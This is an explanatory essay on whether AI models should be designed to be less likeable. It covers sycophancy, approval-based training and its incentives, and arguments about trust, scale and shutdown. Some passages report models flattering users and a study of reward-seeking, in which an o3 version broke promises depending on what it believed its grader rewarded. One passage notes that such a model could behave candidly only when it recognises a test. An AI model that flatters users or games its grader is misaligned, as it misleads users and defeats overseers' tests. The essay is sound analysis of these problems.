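# Should AI Models Be Designed to Be Liked Less Than They Could Be?

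## What it means for a model to be liked less than it could be

A language model's likeability is how much its users enjoy and approve of it. Companies and researchers measure it by users' ratings, their choices between models, or their wish to come back. Developers can deliberately make a model more likeable by giving it a friendlier voice or a more agreeable manner, and the usual training on people's judgments tends to do so even when they don't intend it. Some of the qualities that please users may also make a model less accurate or impair its users' judgment. Some people therefore argue that a safe model should be less likeable than its developer could make it, while others worry that a limit would deprive users of comfort and help.

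Suppose a man tells two AI assistants that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because of a remark she had made a week earlier, and that she now won't answer his messages. One assistant tells him that he was protecting himself and owes nobody an apology. The other asks how the evening looked to his sister when he didn't come. He prefers the assistant that took his side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They had 800 people recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it, over eight turns, with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing model rated its answers about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also about a point more convinced that they had been in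 the right, and less willing to make amends. The match with the birthday quarrel is loose, because the study had no neutral condition (people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval). Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to hold their position. Still, the result shows why ratings alone can't establish whether a model is good for people. A model's approval gap is the difference between how well users rate it and how well it serves them by some independent measure.

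### Four sources of liking

At least four qualities can make a user like a model, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

A warm tone is the most obvious trait that makes a model liked. Warmth is the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendly intent, whether or not the model agrees with them. This definition is close to the one in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). A model can warmly say "That sounds like a miserable week" and still add "I think you should apologise." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, gives a blunt reply and a sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation. Both recommend a practice run and some rest, and they differ mainly in how they treat the panic.

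Human-like design means wording, voice or claims that make a model seem to be a person, such as expressed feelings or a life story. An assistant that told the man about falling out with its own brother would be an example. Relationship-seeking is a related behaviour in which a model tries to form a social bond, for instance through self-disclosure or signs of personal investment in the user. Warmth and human-likeness often rise together. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, set a chatbot to three levels of warmth and three of competence. The 58 participants found the warmer versions more human-like, while competence had no detectable effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed. But a design can seem warm without resembling a human. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of breathing companion robots, people rated an animal-like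 robot about as warm as two humanoid ones, and all three far warmer than a machine-like version.

A model can also be liked for agreeing with its users. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the evidence or the user's interest does not warrant it. If the man was in the right, telling him so is accurate, not sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image, and point out that a reply can do this while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a reply that they did what was right for them contradicts them and affirms what they did.

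The remaining quality is real usefulness: the code runs, or the sister answers. Nobody objects to liking that a model earns this way.

These qualities don't always raise liking, or raise it equally. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read replies that varied separately in agreement and in style, which ranged from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Agreement raised the ratings and shifted people's judgment of the dispute. Style had no detectable effect of its own on either. This is one reason to discuss tone and agreement separately, since a developer could make a model less friendly without making it less flattering.

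Whether usefulness, warm tone, human-like design or sycophancy is a concern depends on how it affects a user's beliefs and choices. A fair standard is calibrated influence, meaning influence exactly as strong as the model's reasons and reliability warrant. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Sycophancy fails the standard almost by definition, and usefulness meets it. Warm tone and human-like design are disputed. A model that claims to have a brother is stating a falsehood, but a sympathetic sentence about a user's bad week needn't misstate anything. Experiments could test whether that sympathy still leads users to give the advice that follows more weight than it warrants.

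### Warmth and competence

The idea that friendliness might lend weight to advice has roots in social psychology. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) review evidence that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns perceived intent, including friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence concerns perceived ability, such as skill and intelligence. In one line of research they describe, these two dimensions accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. People judge warmth faster and give it more weight, because they need to know whether a stranger means well before it matters what the stranger can do. They like people they see as warm and respect those they see as competent.

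The stereotype content model applies the same two dimensions to social groups. Americans in these studies tended to see older people as warm but not competent, and to pity them. They tended to see rich people as competent but cold, and to envy them. They felt contempt for groups they rated low on both dimensions and admiration for groups they rated high on both.

People also judge machines by their warmth and competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants, covering systems from virtual assistants to game-playing programs. Both qualities featured prominently when participants described the systems in their own words, competence somewhat more than warmth. Participants saw a system as warmer when its goals matched human interests. The paper also divides warmth into morality (whether the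 system means well) and sociability (whether it is pleasant). A developer can make a system more sociable by editing its wording, and users may take the result as a sign of good intent.

Two further findings in the review by Fiske and colleagues would matter if they carry over to chatbots. When people judge individuals, their impressions of warmth and competence correlate modestly (the halo effect), so a friendly manner could win a model some credit for ability it lacks. People also give cold behaviour more weight than warm behaviour, attributing a kind act to good manners but an unkind one to character. One curt answer might then reduce people's liking for a model more than one kind answer increases it.

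Studies disagree about how much warmth adds to trust in a chatbot. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws on earlier research in which warmth influenced trust more than competence did. Kadambi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their study, raising competence from the lowest to the highest setting increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for warmth. The lowest competence setting told the chatbot to display minimal competence, so the study may have covered a wider range of ability than users meet in commercial products, which could explain some of the disagreement. Almost all of the effect of warmth came between the minimal and medium settings, with no detectable gain in trust or human-likeness after that.

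These studies measure trust by asking people to report it. Reliance means acting on a model's advice, and either can change without the other. *Personalized to Persuade* cites evidence that warmth affects reliance only subtly, by nudging people to accept a model's answer when they are unsure of their own.

### How approval training works

Approval training means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores fixes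 the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73 percent chance. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes drifting too far from the starting point. Because the score only approximates what people value, optimizing hard for it can make answers worse even as their scores rise.

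According to Lambert, preference training is now one of three stages that follow a model's initial training on text, and it largely affects style. One of the others teaches the question-and-answer format, and the other rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Ratings can also come directly from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations with its assistant to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Meta combined that prediction with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the language model wrote four candidate answers, and training pushed it towards the best-scoring one. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 28 percent in a live test, but the model's tone became more "bubbly"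 and its helpfulness score fell.

### Three versions of the proposal

Meta's recipe makes it easier to see what a limit on likeability could consist of. Suppose, as a simplification, that a developer trains a model to maximise a weighted sum of helpfulness (H), safety (S) and user approval (A):

$$R = w_H H + w_S S + w_A A$$

The mildest proposal is to stop using approval as a training target, which sets $w_A$ to zero. This doesn't limit how much people like the model, and a model trained this way might still delight them. It is also harder to do than it looks. The comparison model in the study by Han and colleagues had zero weight on hearts, but its helpfulness score came from hired annotators choosing between answers, so another kind of approval remained in the training. To remove approval entirely, a developer would need scores that don't depend on anyone's preferences, which exist for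 arithmetic but not for advice about a quarrel with a sister.

A second proposal still rewards approval but limits particular features that raise it. The developer might penalise sycophancy, or forbid invented life stories and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye. The model loses only the likeability those features added, and can otherwise stay as pleasant as before. The developer has to know which features do harm and be able to measure them. Cheng and colleagues note that social sycophancy is hard to check because personal questions rarely have an external ground truth.

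The most radical proposal is to make the model less appealing on purpose, with a flat tone and no small talk. In the formula, $w_A$ becomes negative. This is the only version in which lower liking is the goal. But people also approve of good answers. Han and colleagues found that their scores for hearts and for helpfulness generally rose together, so penalizing approval would probably penalize some usefulness along with the charm.

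All three proposals fit the phrase "liked less than it could be", because the comparison is with the most approval a developer could get by training the same underlying model for it. A model can fall well short of that and still be popular. Arguments against one proposal don't necessarily count against the others. The complaint that people will abandon a dull assistant carries some weight against making one deliberately dull, but very little against a ban on made-up brothers.

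### Whose liking, and when

The people who like a model may be hired annotators or its users. Annotators follow guidelines, which may tell them to rate flattery lower, while users who press a heart button have no guidelines. Han and colleagues treat this difference as a reason to prefer users' signals, arguing that annotators do not represent the people a product is for. Advice can also affect people who don't rate it. If a user asks about a quarrel with a sister, the sister has a stake in the advice, but the training data includes no rating from her.

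Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) reports that models slant their answers to personality questionnaires towards socially desirable traits. These answers may suggest that models want approval, but they don't show how much users like the models.

Timing matters at least as much. A heart records a reaction within seconds, but Han and colleagues also looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day share of hearts that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active. This correlation is adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but it doesn't show that pleasing them made them stay.

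Whether a user comes back is an ambiguous signal. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People can want something they don't like, as when they scroll through a feed for an hour without enjoying it. What they want can also differ from what they endorse on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. The man with the quarrel might rate the flattering assistant highly tonight. A month later, with his sister still silent, he might wish it had asked him a harder question, or he might feel that it was the only kind voice he heard that week, and tonight's rating doesn't show which.

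### Percentage points and Cohen's d

The research reports changes both in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, and in relative terms, as a share of the starting figure. Meta's 28 percent rise in hearts was from 0.1 percent of messages to 0.128 percent, a difference of 0.028 percentage points, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Both figures are correct, but the relative one makes the change sound large and the absolute one makes it sound trivial. Ibrahim and colleagues report that training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points, about seven more errors in every hundred answers, and by 60.3 percent in relative terms. The relative figure is an average over several tests, and tests on which the models rarely made errors before the training pull it up.

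Some published figures don't make clear whether an increase is relative or in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed people's actions "48% more than humans" on general advice questions, where the human rate was 39 percent. The models' rate would be about 58 percent if the increase is relative and 87 percent if it is in percentage points.

Ratings on a scale need another measure, because a point on one questionnaire isn't worth a point on another. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

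$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If one model's ratings average 5.0 and another's average 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.0, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random rating of the better-liked model is higher than a random rating of the other about 64 percent of the time. With a d of 0.2, the figure is about 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the models were equally liked.

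Researchers calculate d in more than one way, though, especially when each participant rates several versions. Kadambi and colleagues report that maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, with a d of 0.40. Under the formula above, that would imply a standard deviation of nearly 3.3, but the standard deviation of ratings from 1 to 7 can't be much more than 3, even if half the participants choose 1 and half choose 7. Their figure matches a different calculation, which uses the test statistic and gives smaller values. Comparisons of d between studies are therefore rough, and it is useful to check the raw difference in points when a paper gives it.

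## Why training on approval can make a model too well liked

If ratings reward something besides quality, an approval gap can open even when users judge sensibly and the developer wants to serve them. A toy model with two traits shows how, though its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose an assistant writes many answers to the same message and its developer keeps one. The answers differ in quality, q, meaning how accurate and useful they are. They also differ in pleasingness, a, meaning whatever else leads people to rate them highly, such as a warm tone, a human-like manner or agreement. Both traits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and they vary independently. The user's rating, R, and the answer's true value to the user, V, depend on both:

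$$R = q + w\,a \qquad\qquad V = q - c\,a$$

Here w is how much credit users give an answer for being pleasing, and c is how much its pleasingness harms them. In the birthday quarrel, an answer telling the man that he owes nobody an apology has a high a. If it also keeps him from making up with his sister, c is positive.

If w = 0.5 and c = 1, the standard deviation of R is $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, or 1.12. A developer who keeps answers two standard deviations above average on R, higher than about 98 percent of the candidates, gets answers with a rating of 2.24. On average, these answers have a quality of 1.79 and a pleasingness of 0.89, which gives a value of 0.89 (all figures are rounded). If the developer could observe V and selected equally hard on it, the value would be 2.83, but users would rate those answers at only 0.71, so the best assistant would be liked much less than it could be.

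A developer could also choose answers on quality alone, ignoring how pleasing they are. This would give a rating of 2.00 and a value of 2.00. Compared with choosing on ratings, it lowers the rating by about a tenth and more than doubles the value. Moving from there to the best possible answers would add another 0.83 of value but lower the rating by 1.29. So even with a high c, dropping approval as a target loses much less rating for the value gained than making an assistant deliberately unappealing does.

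All of this depends on c. The table keeps w at 0.5, so the highest attainable rating is 2.24 in every row.

| Cost of pleasingness, c | Value when choosing on ratings | Value when choosing on value | Pleasingness of the best answers | Rating of the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 2.83 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| −1 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.12 |

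When c = −w, pleasingness benefits users exactly as much as it raises ratings, so there is no gap between R and V. This row in effect represents the view that comfort is a real benefit and that users weigh it correctly. When c = 0, pleasingness does no harm, but choosing on ratings still wastes some effort on it. In the last row, users underrate pleasingness, and the best assistant is *more* pleasing than the one approval training would produce, but rated slightly lower because it gives up some quality.

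The dispute is therefore about the sign and size of c, which determine whether a developer should make a model less or more pleasing. If c were above 2 in this example, choosing answers by their ratings would leave users worse off than choosing at random.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The toy model shows a mild form of this. With c = 1, each extra point of rating comes with 0.4 extra points of value on average, so a developer who chooses by rating gets 40% of the apparent improvement. Ratings are still a useful guide for anyone who discounts them. In more severe cases, heavy selection changes the relationship between the measure and the value it stands for, which is the danger in optimizing hard for a reward model's score.

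Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They consider the standard version, with a reward r and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let g be any behaviour that one can score in an answer, such as agreeing with a false belief. When the optimisation is weak, the average amount of g changes by approximately

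$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[g] \approx \beta \,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

where β is the strength of the optimisation and the covariance runs over answers the starting model already gives. A behaviour spreads if it tends to occur in highly rewarded answers. In the toy model, the covariance of pleasingness with R is w and that of quality is 1, so pleasingness grows at w times the pace of quality.

The exact formula replaces r with $e^{\beta r}$, which gives very high scores more weight as β grows. A few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can then make flattery more common, even if the reward favours corrections on average. But if the starting model almost always corrects a particular error, there are hardly any answers agreeing with that error for training to amplify.

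### What human preference data reward

Whether w is above zero in practice depends on what people prefer when they compare answers. In an early study of this, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two. They had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature mattered with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of being picked, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be picked, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

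Optimising for such preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This made the answers less likely to agree with a user's mistaken guess about a fact. However, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked during its reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training had contributed. The preference model was also trained partly on AI judgments of harmlessness, so it measures human preferences imperfectly.

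A further test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsing answer still won 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were judging someone else's mistake, so wounded pride can't explain much of this. Some of the approval gap may come from raters who cannot recognise quality. The toy model leaves this out because it assumes users see q perfectly.

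More recent work has narrowed the claim that people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices, using an AI grader that separates sycophancy from warranted agreement. It measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, as shares of all comparisons. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

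Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, for instance, raters in both Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points. But the averages hide large differences. Invalid moral or interpersonal claims are the closest match to a man wrongly blaming his sister. On these, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the Anthropic crowdworkers by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3.

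Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe a mistake the prompt contains. Chatbot Arena's users rate answers to their own prompts, so its high figure fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models being compared, so comparing them doesn't test it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred endorsement when asking about their own conflicts, which also fits the conjecture, and they warn that training on such ratings would favour sycophancy.

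A low average isn't enough to predict what training will do, because a reward model scores answers one prompt at a time. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average on most prompts, but the endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the top-scoring one, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers scored higher and reduced it on the others.

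Dropping human raters wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge told to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy can also reward unwarranted agreement, though training a small model on such instructions had a modest effect. Developers can also worsen the problem by giving quick reactions more weight. OpenAI gave this as part of its explanation for the flattery that followed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

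### When people choose what they don't want

Ratings judge an answer directly. Time spent and return visits are less direct measures, because people can want something without liking it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a media platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl and refills it. That might be right if the bowl had held salad, but it held potato chips, and the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away.

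Their user has two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, which happens with probability p (they call this "moreishness"). Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability s. While it does, an item is worth v to it on average, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth 1. With the letters slightly changed from the paper, the expected length of a session, T, and the user's expected net benefit, U, are

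$$T = \frac{1}{1-s} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{v-1}{1-s} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra items the user consumed after those, each of which wastes time worth 1.

Suppose v = 1.4 and s = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user consumes five items and gains 2.0. Raising p to one half lengthens the session to six items and cuts the gain to 1.0. At p = 2/3, the session reaches seven items and the gain is zero. Beyond that point the user, who can foresee all this, stops coming, so engagement peaks exactly where the user gains nothing. If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, by raising s to 5/6, sessions would also have lengthened to six items, but the gain would have risen to 2.4. The platform therefore can't tell from session length which change it has made.

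For assistants, this implies that loyal users are weak evidence of good service, since users in this theory stay until the whole benefit has gone. The analogy is imperfect because a feed supplies the next item by itself, while someone talking to an assistant usually has to write another message. A critic could also dispute the theory's assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and someone who stays up late talking to a chatbot may not regret it.

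A deeper difficulty is that users' preferences may change. According to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), alignment research has usually assumed that people's goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the AI, but human preferences have none of these properties. If months of agreeable conversation made a user less tolerant of disagreement, the training that rewarded agreeableness would have raised w. V could change too, leaving it unclear whether to judge the assistant by what the user valued before or values now.

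### Models that learn what their grader likes

Training on approval makes some kinds of answer more common. Newer theory considers whether a language model could also learn to represent whoever is grading it and adapt its answers to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model with a fixed habit of flattery would flatter everyone, whereas a reward-seeker might flatter one grader and be blunt with another.

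A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developer intends behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had been taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had been taught that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

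One explanation for the increase is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task, while a particular trick helps in only a few. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of this, in which reward-seeking takes over once training is varied enough, even if it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The effect does not appear in every model, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

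This evidence about likeability is indirect, because the o3 experiments mainly used coding and honesty tasks with automated graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat the same model might rely on simple cues of user satisfaction. If reward-seeking did extend to human approval, sycophancy would be harder to test for, because an assistant that recognised the test could give the candid answers it expected to be rewarded.

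### Correlated traits, mixed signals and varying costs

The toy model is safest as a guide to small changes from an assistant's current level of friendliness, because its linear relationships can't hold over a wide range. Whenever c is positive, they imply that a colder answer is always better. In reality, some friendliness probably helps a user take in advice and a great deal of it gets in the way, so c would be negative at low levels of friendliness and positive at high ones.

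Quality and pleasingness are also unlikely to be independent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training can spread a trait that the reward ignores. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which for traits visible in a model's output reduces to

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a given answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. In a simulation with 8,192 prompt–answer pairs, a trait with no effect on reward rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. The equation also closely matched changes in sycophancy when the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct,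 but when hints are usually right, answers that follow them are more likely to be correct.

Choosing on quality alone can still make a model more pleasing, which weakens the case for the mildest proposal, to stop rewarding approval. If quality and pleasingness have a correlation of 0.3, choosing on quality alone raises pleasingness by 0.6, and with c = 1 the value falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The real correlation may be positive for some traits and negative for others, since hearts were associated with helpfulness in the Meta study, while the warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues increased errors.

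Developers rarely train on one signal, which helps. Suppose the developer in the original example adds a separate measure of quality with the same weight as the rating, so that the target becomes R + q. The value rises from 0.89 to 1.46, recovering more than half of what it had lost relative to choosing on quality alone, while the rating falls only from 2.24 to 2.18. Developers can also target individual behaviours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how common a behaviour already is and how much reward it earns to predict whether reinforcement learning will amplify it. The model's developers then changed the reward to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

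Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the toy model, the matching correction subtracts w·a, leaving only quality. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises unwarranted agreement, and they caution that training against an imperfect detector could exploit its mistakes. Soft endorsement of a user's side in a quarrel is harder to detect than formatting.

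Finally, c varies between conversations. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the conflict between impulse and reflection differs from person to person. The same kind reply may steady a grieving user and mislead one who is about to send an angry message. If c is 1 in half of all conversations and −0.5 in the other half, choosing on ratings gives an average value of 1.57. The best uniform level of pleasingness, set for the average c of 0.25, gives 2.06. An assistant that could recognise when pleasingness does harm would reach 2.53, a further gain nearly as large as the gain from finding the best uniform level.

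## The arguments for and against a limit on likeability

The toy model represented every harm of a pleasing answer with one number, c, and included only the effects on the person who asked. It therefore left out some of the harms cited in arguments for limiting likeability, such as millions of people learning the same error from one AI model. It also left out some arguments against a limit, mainly the claim that adults have a right to a pleasant assistant even if it does them some harm.

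### Trust that reliability hasn't earned

People tend to trust advisers they like, but charm is poor evidence of accuracy. Making a model more likeable without making it more accurate may therefore lead users to trust it too much. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of how to shape an AI agent's personality, concludes that human-like design raises engagement and trust but "also fosters misplaced trust". It advises designers to make it clear to users that they are talking to a machine. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

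Pritchard (2026) goes further in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, drawing on the philosophy of trust to argue that generative AI doesn't meet the conditions for being a trustworthy source of information. If so, nobody's trust in it is earned, whether or not charm produced that trust. Someone could accept this and still rely on a chatbot because of its track record, as they would a thermometer.

The argument from trust depends on the assumption that people already trust models too much. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question, a user who treats it as right 99 percent of the time should trust it less. But a user who treats it as right 70 percent of the time should trust it more, and liking the model might help that user do so. Warmth is a clumsy way to raise trust, though, because it probably makes wrong answers more believable along with right ones. A model that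 flagged its doubtful answers would help both users. Warmth also doesn't always increase acceptance. *The Decision to Verify* cites other research in which warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but didn't make people more willing to accept it.

All of this can happen without bad motives. Kirk and colleagues think that a model's social influence may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Even a model carefully trained to serve its users will make mistakes, and the more persuasive it is, the fewer of them users will catch. A well-meaning developer therefore has a reason not to make a model more persuasive than the arguments it gives.

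One argument against a limit is that persuasion also helps people accept good advice. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the model is right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers are right. With a plain version of the model, users reject 10 percent of the right answers and accept 60 percent of the wrong ones, which makes 15 mistakes. With a charming version, they reject 5 percent of the right answers and accept 80 percent of the wrong ones, which makes 12.5. If only 60 answers were right, the same rates would lead to 30 mistakes with the plain version and 35 with the charming one. The two versions lead to the same number of mistakes when 80 answers are right.

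Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Even at 90 percent accuracy, the charming version does worse if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case for a question about a drug dose. So the argument weakens as models become more accurate on everyday questions, but it remains strong where a single error can do serious harm.

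### The same mistake many times over

A model can mislead far more people than a persuasive friend can. A few companies supply the models that most people use, and copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so slightly too much influence in each conversation can add up to a great deal. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, point out that modest effects could have an enormous total impact across hundreds of millions of interactions. They use this to argue that a model's character matters, but don't conclude that it should be less likeable. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, does want a limit. He asks for regulation that protects people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, and one of his concerns is that a "handful of companies" control systems that can subtly influence behaviour.

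Shared errors are harder to notice, though not more numerous on average. Suppose a million people ask the same yes-or-no question of different advisers, who each have an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. About 50,000 people will get the wrong answer, and most of them will find out if they compare answers with a few others. If everyone asks one model with the same error rate, the expected number of wrong answers is still 50,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that all million people are wrong together. The man who missed his sister's birthday dinner could normally check an assistant's advice with his mother, but that helps less if she has asked the same assistant.

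Knox and colleagues extend the worry to people who don't use AI companions but have friends who do. They suggest that if a growing share of social influence comes from similar systems, people may become more alike and a society's values may stop changing. They also describe the opposite danger, that agreeable companions could encourage each user's eccentricities until people have less in common. They doubt that the two effects would cancel out, but both are hypotheses.

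One remedy is to have many models with distinct characters. Nolan, in *Embracing A World Of Many AI Personalities*, looks forward to hundreds of them, the best of which would act as peers who challenge the people they work with. But models can differ in manner and still get the same facts wrong. This may be true of two versions of Claude with the same foundation training, which Nolan compares to identical twins.

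Scale also multiplies the effects of good advice. The argument from scale shows why small effects deserve attention, but not whether they are good or bad.

### Users who won't give up a flawed model

Developers sometimes need to correct or withdraw a model, and users who have grown attached to it may resist. People probably grow attached more readily to a model they like, so likeability could make a dangerous model harder to remove. Researchers have long asked whether an AI system will let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues ask whether people who feel for a system will be willing to switch it off, even if they believe it is dangerous, and call this the empathic shutdown problem. They compare such users to families who protect a relative who has committed a crime.

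Kirk and colleagues raise a similar concern about corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system without resistance. A model can satisfy that principle in its own behaviour and still be hard to shut down, because its users object.

People have already been protective of machines in milder cases, where none of them was shielding a system they knew to be dangerous. Japanese owners held mourning ceremonies for Sony's robot dogs when repair services ended. In an experiment that Knox and colleagues describe, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it fearfully objected to being turned off. Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job after he campaigned for the rights of the company's LaMDA chatbot and disclosed confidential information.

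People also protest when a company withdraws a dull tool that they depend on, so making models less likeable would prevent only some of these protests. And users may be right to resist, because an update can make a model worse, and the grief of losing a companion is a harm that a developer should count.

The remedies that Knox and colleagues suggest apply to particular features and to product planning, and they don't require a model that people like less overall. By default, they want companions to be open about being software and to avoid expressing fear or suffering, except where designers genuinely believe that a system deserves moral protection. They also want designers to plan how relationships end, as with some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which found a partner and moved away instead of dying.

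### Whether a truthful warm tone can manipulate

Some people object to charm because of how it influences users, regardless of what it leads them to believe. On this view, respecting people means influencing them through reasons. Affection can change what people think or do without giving them a reason, so it is a kind of manipulation that developers should restrain. Leo XIV comes close to this view when he warns that overly affectionate chatbots can become "hidden architects of our emotional states".

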